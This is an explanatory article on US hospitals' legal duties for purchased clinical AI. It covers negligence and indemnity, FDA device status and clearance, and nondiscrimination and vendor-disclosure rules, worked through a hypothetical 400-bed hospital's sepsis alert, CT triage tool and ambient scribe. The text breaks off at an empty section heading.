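# Hospital liability for purchased clinical AI: who is legally responsible, and which duties stay with the buyer

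## Why buying clinical AI does not hand over the hospital's legal duties

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or a language model to inform, document or make decisions about patients' care. US hospitals get most of theirs from outside companies. When such a tool contributes to a mistake, responsibility depends on the hospital's purchase contract and several bodies of law: negligence, product liability, Medicare payment conditions, civil rights law and privacy law. Most of these rules are older than the software, but Alaap Shah, a health lawyer interviewed for PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), stresses that they still apply. A tool whose recommendations differ between demographic groups can lead to a discrimination claim, and a tool that influences a doctor's decision can become evidence in a malpractice case.

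The question matters more as more hospitals adopt AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a survey that 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025, and weighted the answers to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used AI. The most common use, at 73%, was the ambient scribe, software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note. They also found that 70% used models that predict how an inpatient's condition will develop, and 55% used AI to help read medical images. Of the hospitals with AI, 88% had at least one tool from an independent developer and 75% had one from the company that supplies their electronic health record. About half also reported tools they had developed themselves, though Richwine and colleagues suspect that most of these are adjusted versions of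 commercial models. Hospitals reported only whether they used a tool, so a trial in one clinic counts the same as use on every ward.

The supply of clinical AI has grown too. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before their makers may sell them, keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, the list grew from 1,451 entries at the end of 2025 to 1,614 in the update of September 4, 2026, whose latest entry is dated June 29. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete, and it also leaves out the many hospital tools, such as ambient scribes, that their makers never submitted as devices.

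### The parties, and an example hospital

The *developer* builds the tool and, as the company that sells or licenses it, is also the *vendor*. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the tool on patients. Clinicians read the output and decide whether to act on it. Over 80% of the 1,692 doctors in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI professionally. Nearly half of adults do not know whether AI has played a part in their care, according to Mukherjee's *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (2026).

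No single agency follows a clinical AI tool from design through daily use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) maps the federal regulators. Besides the FDA, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the conditions a hospital must meet to be paid by Medicare, and the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims by sellers. A separate office certifies health record software, and HIPAA governs the privacy and security of patient data. Liability insurers pay claims made against a hospital or developer, up to the limits of the policy, while health insurers, including Medicare, pay for care and attach conditions to the money.

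Now take a hypothetical hospital with 400 beds. It treats Medicare patients, employs its nurses and most of its physicians, and relies on an independent group of radiologists. It buys three tools:

- a sepsis alert inside its health record system, which reads vital signs and laboratory results and warns the ward when a patient appears to be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection;
- an FDA-cleared program that flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans, so that a radiologist looks at those scans first;
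- an ambient scribe.

This hospital, the running example from here on, is an ordinary one. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of hospitals with 400 or more beds used predictive AI connected to the health record in 2024. Of all the hospitals using such models, 80% had some from their record vendor, as this one does. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of the hospitals using image-reading tools relied only on sources other than their record vendor for them. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) estimated that 62.6% of the hospitals on Epic, the largest record system, had adopted an AI scribe or were installing one by June 2025. That may be somewhat high, since Yang and Graetz counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter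 once the system was.

### Liability, compliance and contract

People who ask whether a hospital is "liable" for its AI may have any of three things in mind.

*Liability*, strictly, is the legal obligation to compensate someone who was harmed. A hospital's liability arises mostly through negligence. A patient suing for negligence must prove that the hospital or clinician had a duty to take care of them, did not meet the *standard of care*, and injured them by that failure. The standard of care is what a reasonable professional or hospital would have done in the circumstances. Neither a bad outcome nor a wrong output from the software proves negligence. If the sepsis alert fails to go off and the patient dies, the court will ask what a competent nurse or physician would have noticed without it, and what a competent hospital would have done to check that the alert worked.

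The legal standard is other people's reasonable conduct, so it changes as practice changes. Mello and Guha (2024) point out in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that deciding not to adopt healthcare AI could eventually be seen as the harmful choice. A hospital therefore can't permanently avoid liability risk by refusing to buy it.

A hospital owes a *compliance duty* to a regulator or a government payer, and can breach it even when nobody has been hurt. Federal civil rights rules, for example, require hospitals that take federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs. A hospital that makes no such effort is in breach even if all its tools work well. The consequences differ from those of a lawsuit and include investigations, corrective plans, penalties and, at the extreme, loss of federal funding.

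The hospital and the developer usually owe *contract obligations* only to each other. The developer promises updates, support or a certain level of performance. The hospital promises to pay, and often to install the tool as instructed and to keep a clinician reviewing its output. Buying the tool can therefore add to the hospital's duties.

In an invented example, a hospital's sepsis alert stops reading one laboratory value correctly after a software update. Nobody at the hospital checks it, and a patient loses both feet to an infection that the staff should have caught. The patient sues only the hospital and wins $3 million. The hospital's contract includes an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover the hospital's losses from software errors, capped at $1 million. The hospital still owes the patient the full $3 million, because the patient never signed the contract and the judgment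 is against the hospital. The hospital or its insurer can then claim $1 million from the developer, but will recover nothing if the developer has gone bankrupt. If a federal inspector later asks why no one tested the alert after the update, the indemnity does not excuse the hospital. At most, it might reimburse part of a penalty, if its wording covers penalties.

So a contract can move the cost of a patient's claim. It cannot discharge the hospital's duty to the patient or to the government.

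### Why duties follow roles

Most of a hospital's legal duties come from its role, which buying an AI tool does not change. A hospital owes reasonable care because it treats patients. It owes duties to CMS and under civil rights law because it takes federal money, and privacy duties because it holds medical records. It is liable for its nurses' negligence because it employs them, a principle called vicarious liability.

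The Medicare rules come closest to stating the principle outright. *Condition of participation* (2021), in eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, requires each participating hospital to have a governing body "legally responsible for the conduct of the hospital". A later paragraph of the rule, as reproduced by the law library Chan Robles, also makes that body responsible for services furnished in the hospital, whether or not under contract. The parallel rule for rural emergency hospitals, also in eCFR, adds that the governing body must ensure that a contractor's services allow the facility to meet its own obligations.

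Responsibility for "the conduct of the hospital" is broad enough to cover the choice and use of equipment, so the hospital gains little by arguing that a software licence is a product and not a "contracted service". The word "service" fits the scribe fairly well, because a company runs it on its own servers, but it fits a model built into the health record less well.

In civil rights law, the government has directly addressed purchased algorithms. Section 92.210 of the federal health regulations prohibits covered entities from discriminating through their use of decision tools. Receiving Medicare payments is enough to bring a provider under the rule, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) reports that when the Department of Health and Human Services proposed the rule in 2022, it said providers are not liable for algorithms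 they did not develop but may be liable for decisions they make in reliance on them. The department thus separated the developer's responsibility for the algorithm from the hospital's responsibility for its decisions. The paper also notes that the rule was still in force in October 2026, although an executive order has told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone.

The rule about roles has limits. The radiologists in the example are not the hospital's employees, so the hospital is not automatically liable if one of them ignores a correctly flagged brain bleed. Some courts, however, hold hospitals liable for independent doctors whom patients reasonably took for hospital staff. A developer that stores patient recordings for the scribe takes on privacy duties of its own, alongside the hospital's. A hospital that rewrites a purchased model, or uses it for a purpose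 the maker never intended, may take on some of the maker's duties, including those that depend on whether the software is a medical device.

### The case for making the designer answer

Many people will think this puts responsibility on the wrong party. The developer chose the training data, designed the system and knows its error rates. It can fix a fault once for every customer and spread the cost of injuries across them. The hospital has only a score on a screen and a manual. If a manufacturer ships a defective infusion pump, few people think the hospital should bear the loss, and it is not obvious why a defective algorithm should be different.

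A mathematical model by Luan and colleagues gives the worry some theoretical support. In the model, a firm decides how accurate to make a tool for two groups of patients, one of which costs more to serve well, and a physician then decides when to use it. The physician faces a penalty when following the tool harms a patient in the group it serves worse. A modest penalty made the physician use the tool less for those patients and did little to improve it. The firm put more effort into accuracy for that group only as the penalty grew, and use then recovered. Penalizing the physician can therefore lead the firm to improve the tool, but a small penalty may mostly keep the tool from the patients the rule protects. The model is simplified in that it assumes the physician knows the tool's accuracy for each group, and it leaves out malpractice law.

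Much of a clinical AI tool's performance is settled after the sale. Whoever configures a hospital's sepsis alert picks the score at which it fires. The hospital decides who receives the alert and how many nurses are on duty to respond, and its patients may be older or sicker than those in the training data. Conteh and colleagues cite evidence that radiology systems lost much of their accuracy when hospitals used them on patients unlike those they were trained on. The developer can't see most of this from outside. A buyer also can't rely on FDA clearance to settle how well a tool will work. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for linked trials and publications on every AI device the agency had cleared by early December 2025, and found three devices that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

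The maker does carry some legal duties. It must obtain FDA authorisation and must not market the product deceptively. Patients can also sue developers, and courts sometimes let these claims proceed. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, one of 51 decisions on injuries from software that Mello and Guha examined, a court allowed a claim over a drug-ordering program whose confusing screen led physicians to believe they had scheduled a medication when they had not. But the comparison with a pump is weaker in court, because courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, most states require the patient to identify a safer alternative design, and federal law blocks the claim altogether for some devices.

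The developer's contract can also weaken a claim against it. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, which Mello and Guha describe, a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence left final decisions to the physicians. The licence thus helped to protect the developer, though it could not have relieved the physicians of their duty to the patient. Some scholars and legislators want statutes to shift more of the burden back to developers, but for now a hospital recovers from a developer mainly through the terms it negotiated.

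Those contract terms also affect the hospital's access to evidence. According to Shah's law firm, Epstein Becker Green, developers often hold the system logs and performance data that a hospital would need to explain a failure. If the CT program misses a bleed, the hospital may have to ask the vendor what the software did, and unless the contract gives it a right to the logs, it may not get an answer until a lawsuit compels one.

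## Checking whether a tool is a medical device and what its clearance covers

Because the FDA reviews only medical devices, the hospital first has to find out which of its three tools are devices. Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify. The hospital can look up what the FDA authorised for a device, but if a tool is not a device, usually nobody outside the company had to check its accuracy.

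### The exclusion for decision support

Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act took out five kinds of software: programs for hospital administration, wellness products, electronic patient records, programs that store or display data, and some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. Vendors of predictive tools rely mostly on the decision-support exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(E). Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out its four conditions. The developer must intend the software:

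1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as practice guidelines;
3. to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
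4. to let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

The software must meet all four criteria. Even then, the FDA can bring it back under its authority in certain circumstances, according to FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA’s Regulation of Software*.

The developer decides for itself whether its product qualifies, with no certification required, and the FDA may never review that decision. A hospital can check the developer's reasoning against the FDA's *Step 6*, part of an online guide to its software rules, or against the full guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance does not bind developers or courts, but it is the best evidence of which products the agency will pursue.

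Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the data it uses. Under its current guidance, the FDA (2026) treats any program that interprets a CT scan, a heart tracing or a genetic sequence as a device. A single laboratory result counts as medical information and a stream of readings from a glucose monitor counts as a pattern, but the agency acknowledges a continuum between them. Vital signs are harder to classify. Hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from the patient's record count as a pattern, while routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally do not.

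The FDA also considers the software's output, and counts it as a recommendation if it gives the clinician several options, ranked or not, but not if it gives one specific diagnosis or instruction.

Independent review is the hardest criterion for machine-learning tools to meet. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results, and that the output flag missing or unexpected inputs. In one FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still classes it as a device because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it considered, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or what drove the recommendation. The agency expects developers to provide this information even when the software is proprietary. A vendor that claims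 the exclusion but refuses to explain its model therefore weakens its claim, and the hospital should raise this before it signs.

Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review condition no matter how much the developer discloses. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert prompted them. The agency argues that this bias grows when clinicians have no time to consider anything else.

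### What the January 2026 revision changed

The FDA issued its first final guidance on these conditions in September 2022. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added requirements Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026 without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

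The most important change is that the 2026 text drops the FDA's 2022 statement about risk scores, which said that software giving a patient's probability of a specific disease fails the recommendation condition and is therefore a device. Software that gives a single specific output still fails the condition, but if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA says it will exercise "enforcement discretion". The product is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can change its mind.

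The FDA's examples show how narrow the allowance is. A program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test does not need FDA review. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. The guidance gives no cut-off, so it is unclear whether the FDA would regulate a one-week or one-month prediction.

The revision also relaxed the disclosure requirements for independent review. Developers may now summarise their general approach at a level of detail suited to the user, which helps them protect trade secrets but gives a hospital less to evaluate unless its contract requires more.

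Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue that research must keep up with deployment now that the FDA has relaxed key requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency was sometimes too strict with low-risk software, but they still worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. By contrast, Dreyer and Hillis (2026), in *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, complain that the agency loosened too little, since it defended the current system when a petition argued that the system does not suit newer AI.

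The January decision-support guidance remains in effect, and little has happened since to alter the test. On January 7 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports, and on January 29 it reissued the decision-support guidance with a minor correction. In August it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency states in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The paper contains 26 questions, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has since put AI among its guidance priorities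 for the fiscal year that began in October.

### Sorting the hospital's three tools

Of the three tools, only the CT program is certain to have gone through FDA review, because it analyses a medical image, which is enough to make it a device.

The sepsis alert is also a device under the FDA's interpretation. The agency's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and raises an alarm. An alarm is a specific output that supports an urgent decision. The new allowance for single outputs does not exempt the alert, because it covers only software that meets every other condition.

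Yet a hospital that asks its record vendor for the alert's clearance may learn that there is none. MedCity News (2026) reports that many sepsis tools have run without FDA review, as general decision support. According to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers adopted a sepsis tool from the record vendor Epic without that review, and University of Michigan researchers then found that it performed poorly. Corso, Kim and colleagues report in *Bridging the gap* that ambiguous rules and light enforcement let such practices continue, even though health systems know that some of their software falls under FDA oversight.

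A record vendor can still argue that its alert is not a medical device, because the statute mentions neither urgency nor single outputs. If the alert shows the heart rate, temperature and laboratory values behind it, the vendor can say a nurse could review its basis in a minute. The FDA would reply that nurses on a busy ward rarely have time to do so. A court would interpret the statute for itself, particularly since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies on unclear laws.

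The hospital does not need to settle this dispute, because the vendor has the duty to obtain clearance. But if the vendor has no clearance, no regulator has examined its accuracy figures, so the hospital has to rely more on its own testing. The hospital can also ask why the vendor has no clearance when a competitor does. The FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis alert on April 30, 2026.

The scribe stays outside FDA review as long as it only drafts the note. Its vendor can argue that documenting a visit is not diagnosis, or rely on the exclusions for patient records and administration. But the FDA judges each software function separately, so a new feature can be a device even if the rest of the scribe is not. If an update lets the scribe suggest a diagnosis or an order, that feature has to meet the four conditions. A scribe may also copy laboratory results into the note under the exclusion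 for displaying data. Congress withheld that exclusion from software that its developer intends to interpret the results, in a provision quoted in FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation*. A scribe that listened for signs of illness in the patient's voice would very likely be a device, since the FDA's examples of devices include software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough.

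The hospital probably won't find FDA-reviewed versions of such generative AI features yet. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### Three routes to market

For the tools that are devices, the developer's route through the FDA tells the hospital what kind of question the agency asked.

| Route | When it applies | What the developer must show |
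|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that earlier device, the *predicate*: the same intended use, and technical differences that leave it as safe and effective |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind but of low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under general rules and any special ones the FDA sets. The device can then serve as a predicate for others |
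| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Valid scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that this device is safe and effective |

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA compares a device with an older product instead of judging it from scratch. The FDA calls these devices *cleared*, though hospital staff often call any authorised tool "FDA approved". Premarket approval, a separate route, gives developers the most protection from patients' lawsuits.

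In 2024 the FDA created a category for sepsis-prediction software by granting a De Novo request for an earlier product, which allowed Bayesian to apply for its sepsis alert by 510(k). The FDA's database record, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), shows that the agency received the application on March 6, 2025 and took almost 14 months to decide. Suchi Saria, the company's founder, told MedCity News that Bayesian had spent years working with the FDA on a reliable definition of sepsis, validation across different hospitals, and the risks of missed cases and of staff tiring of alerts. A 510(k) can therefore rest on a good deal of evidence.

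Luan and colleagues note that many listed AI devices reached the market with limited or no publicly reported clinical evaluation, which fits Lunde's finding that researchers had evaluated only three on patient outcomes. Developers commonly test on stored cases with known answers. Such a test can show that a program finds bleeds on scans, but not that patients recover better when a radiologist uses it. Because the amount of testing varies so much among devices that took the same regulatory route, the hospital should read the FDA's public summary of each device, which describes the studies the developer submitted.

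### What clearance leaves open

Even a good study may be a poor guide to how a tool will perform on this hospital's patients. Suppose the CT program catches 95% of bleeds and correctly passes 95% of clean scans. In a test set of 200 scans, half of them with bleeds, it flags 95 bleeds and 5 clean scans, so 95% of its flags are right. The hospital then runs it on 2,000 head scans, of which 100 show a bleed, and it flags 95 bleeds and 95 clean scans. Its error rates are the same, but half its flags are now false, and radiologists may start to ignore them.

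A model can also score well for reasons that make it useless on the ward. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes a sepsis model that performed poorly, which reviewers traced to its use of intravenous antibiotic orders as a predictor. Physicians who order these antibiotics already suspect an infection. UC San Diego adds that hospitals cannot compare basic facts like this across the dozens of sepsis models on sale. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) cites research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had tested it locally for accuracy and 44% for bias.

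Clearance also covers only a stated purpose. The hospital's CT program is cleared to move suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. If an emergency physician sends patients home because the program did not flag their scans, the physician is using it to rule out a bleed, a use the FDA never assessed. Similarly, according to the FDA's *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), Bayesian's alert is not for monitoring how a patient responds to treatment, so a falling score is a poor reason to stop antibiotics.

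Using a device outside its cleared purpose is not in itself illegal. Federal law lets practitioners use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. That protection fits a physician's decision about one patient better than a hospital's decision to build an uncleared use into its standard workflow, which makes the choice for everyone. Either way, the hospital can no longer rely on the developer's evidence for the uncleared use.

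A developer must file a new 510(k) for a change to a cleared device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, but the developer makes the first judgement about which changes qualify. Since the end of 2022, developers have been able to ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan lists the changes the developer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Changes within the plan need no new submission, so a developer can correct a model that is losing accuracy without waiting months for review. However, the version on the ward may then lawfully differ from the one the FDA examined. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* lists liability for harm from such changing algorithms among the unresolved questions. The FDA authorised no change plan for Bayesian's alert. If a device does have a plan, the hospital should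 ask for a copy and for notice before each update.

Clearance also does not resolve a discrimination complaint. Luan and colleagues point out that Section 92.210, the civil rights rule on decision tools, covers flowcharts and calculators as well as AI. It therefore applies whether or not the tool is a device. The evidence behind a clearance may not help the hospital much with such a complaint, because Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found failures to test for bias in patient subgroups.

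### When the hospital becomes the manufacturer

So far the FDA's requirements have fallen on the developer. They can shift to a hospital, because federal device rules treat anyone who designs or assembles a finished device as a manufacturer, and anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use as a *remanufacturer*. A chapter in *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) notes that hospitals may co-develop a system, train it on their own records or build it entirely in-house.

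Modifying a tool is the easiest way for a hospital to use it outside its clearance by accident. A hospital that picks an alert threshold within the range the sepsis vendor allows is only configuring the product. But if its data team retrains the model on local patients, neither the vendor nor the FDA has evaluated how the retrained model performs.

Combining tools can have the same effect. The FDA accepts the results of a legally marketed device as medical information when staff use them as the labelling describes, so a screen that only lists the CT program's findings beside the patient's laboratory results may well meet the exclusion. But if the hospital merges the CT flag and the sepsis score into one number that triggers a call to an emergency team, it has designed a new output that has its own purpose and supports an urgent decision.

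The clearest case is a tool the hospital builds from scratch, which general-purpose language models have made easy. In an afternoon, a physician can write a prompt that searches admission notes for likely strokes. The hospital then intends the model for diagnosis, even though the company that sells it did not.

Section 510(g) of the Act exempts licensed practitioners from registering with the FDA if they make devices solely for use in their own professional practice, and the FDA's regulations tie the 510(k) duty to registration. The product is still a device. The exemption suits a single physician better than a hospital. Under the FDA's policy on medical apps, a physician who creates an app and shares it with colleagues in the same group practice is not a manufacturer, but one who promotes it to physicians in general is a manufacturer. A hospital that sells its sepsis model, or offers it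 to unrelated hospitals, is therefore clearly outside the exemption.

Between those points the law is uncertain. The exemption refers to licensed practitioners, and a hospital is a corporation that employs them. A health system that installs its own model in twelve hospitals could argue that all its clinicians share one practice, but Congress wrote the exemption with individual practitioners in mind. The question has so far been mostly theoretical because enforcement has been light. A hospital in this position should at least record who built the tool, for what purpose, and how it was tested, since it has no outside developer to ask.

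Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to settle the matter. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he proposes separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that these models are regulated but not treated as commercial devices. UC San Diego, itself an academic centre, asks for one approach to health AI, regardless of who built it.

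## Checking a purchased tool for discrimination after vendor disclosure rules were cut

Civil rights law applies to a decision tool no matter who built it. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in any health program that receives federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, that explains how this prohibition applies to clinical tools.

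### Who and what the rule covers

HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) applies to "covered entities", which are recipients of federal financial assistance, HHS itself, and bodies set up under the insurance part of the Act. HHS also began to count Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' services, as federal assistance. The independent radiologists who read the example hospital's CT scans bill Part B, so they probably have their own duties under the rule. The developer usually has none, since selling software to a hospital does not make a company a recipient of federal assistance. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, explained how it applies to AI in an open letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025).

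The rule defines a "patient care decision support tool" as any automated or non-automated method a covered entity uses to support clinical decisions. The sepsis alert and the CT program qualify. Software that books appointments, assigns billing codes or orders supplies does not, because it does not support clinical decisions. But the Office for Civil Rights counts resource allocation as a covered function when it affects care, so a scheduling program that ranked patients by predicted medical urgency would probably qualify.

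It is less clear whether the scribe meets the definition. Writing down a visit is not a clinical decision, but doctors later rely on the note. Even if the scribe doesn't meet it, Section 1557 still covers the hospital's care as a whole, so a hospital would be unwise to ignore a scribe that makes many more mistakes with patients who have foreign accents.

Section 92.210, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), has three short paragraphs:

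- (a) A covered entity must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- (b) It has "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- (c) For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination.

Paragraph (a) took effect on July 5, 2024, and the duties to identify and mitigate followed on May 1, 2025.

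Those two duties apply only to tools with inputs that "measure" one of the six traits. A date of birth measures age, but a postcode or a patient's past medical spending measures none of the six, although either may correlate closely with race. If a tool uses only such proxies, the text of (b) does not require the hospital to identify it. Paragraph (a) has no such limit, so a hospital that learns that a spending variable is pushing Black patients down a referral list cannot defend itself by pointing out that the tool has no field for race.

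The Office for Civil Rights has read the mitigation duty more broadly than the text suggests. Its letter cites pulse oximeters, the fingertip sensors that estimate blood oxygen, as a tool whose risks a hospital may have to mitigate. Oximeters don't take race as an input, but they can overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin, who may then get care late or not at all.

### What counts as a reasonable effort

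The rule does not prescribe any particular steps. The office suggests reading published research, keeping a register of the hospital's AI tools and asking vendors which inputs their tools use. In deciding whether a hospital did enough, it looks at each case separately and may consider:

- the hospital's size and resources, since it expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice;
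- what information was available at the time about possible discrimination;
- whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended and regulators approved, or adapted it;
- whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination, or the hospital had found a protected trait among the inputs;
- whether the hospital has a process for evaluating the tools it adopts.

The example hospital has 400 beds and its own IT staff, so the office would expect a lot from it. Adapting a tool also counts against a hospital. For example, retraining a sepsis model on local patients weakens any argument that the hospital relied on the developer's work.

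The factor about information from the developer probably doesn't reward a hospital for knowing little, because the office treats asking the vendor as an ordinary step and suggests that procurement staff do it before every purchase. If the vendor won't answer, the office suggests that IT staff test whether the tool's output changes when a protected trait changes. A hospital that did neither would have trouble showing that its efforts were reasonable.

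Mitigation also depends on the circumstances. The office's main example is an equation for kidney function that gave a different result if the clinician selected "Black". Because of its use, fewer Black patients were referred to kidney specialists or placed on transplant lists. A hospital could switch to the newer equation, which does not adjust for race, or keep the old one if it made reasonable efforts to ensure that Black patients did not lose referrals because of it. For oximeters, the office suggests teaching staff about the error, telling them to look at other signs of breathing trouble, and auditing whether they do.

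The office scrutinises the use of race more closely than the use of age. It considers age more likely to have a clinical purpose, and says using it may not need extensive mitigation. The letter does not rank sex against either.

### Working through the sepsis alert

Suppose the hospital's sepsis alert uses age and sex along with vital signs and laboratory results. The hospital has to identify the alert under (b) because it supports clinical decisions and age and sex are protected traits. In practice, someone enters it in a register with its version, inputs and the threshold at which it fires.

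The hospital then needs to know why the model uses each trait. There is a plausible clinical reason to use age, since sepsis is more common and more deadly in old people. The vendor should be able to show how much accuracy the model loses without it. Even so, a model trained mostly on elderly patients may give a 25-year-old a lower score than a 75-year-old with the same readings, so the hospital will want to know how many young patients with sepsis it misses.

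Sex is useful for this check because IT staff can copy a test record, change only the sex and compare the scores. In an invented example, the record scores 0.54 as a man and 0.46 as a woman, and the alert fires at 0.50. A nurse would be called to the man but not to the woman, although all their other readings are identical. That alone does not prove discrimination, because men with those readings may really be more likely to have sepsis, but it gives the hospital a specific difference to investigate.

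The hospital checks its records for the past year. The alert fired in time for 80 of 100 men who turned out to have sepsis and for 68 of 100 women. If the alert were equally good for both, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in twenty, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. For smaller groups, such as patients with a particular disability, a single hospital may never collect enough cases to be sure. But the duty concerns the risk of discrimination, so the hospital should not wait for certainty before acting.

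The hospital can ask the vendor for a version that does not use sex, and test whether that version does better for women. It can also lower the threshold for everyone. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.44 the alert catches 79 of the women and 86 of the men, but false alarms rise from 40 to 60 a week. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 7, but the nurses have extra work. Lowering the threshold only for women would add fewer false alarms, but the hospital itself would then be sorting patients by sex and would need good clinical evidence to defend doing so. Whatever it chooses, it can record its reasons and tell nurses that the absence of an alert does not rule out sepsis.

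Because the duty to identify is ongoing, the hospital has to check the tool again when the vendor changes the model. An update can add an input that the previous version did not use.

### What vendors had to disclose

All this depends on knowing what goes into the model. Since January 1, 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has allowed the hospital to get this information about the sepsis alert from its record vendor. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies health record software. Developers don't have to get their software certified, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's data exchange programs.

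HTI-1 dealt with predictive decision support, which HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines as technology intended to support decisions using models that learn relationships from training or example data. Certified software that offered such a tool had to show its users 31 "source attributes". People usually call the resulting disclosure a *model card*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes included:

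- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use and patient population;
- its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from;
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed;
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

The attributes also covered whether the model used traits such as race, sex or date of birth as inputs, which a hospital needs to know for paragraph (b). Developers had to apply risk management to their tools and keep the information up to date.

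The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) had already made its first "Model Facts" label for a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch. The federal rule cited the label several times, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

The disclosure rule covered only tools that health record vendors distributed. The example hospital could expect a model card for its sepsis alert, but generally not for a CT program or scribe that it bought from an independent company. It could therefore never rely on model cards alone to meet its duties under 92.210.

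### Why ONC removed the requirement

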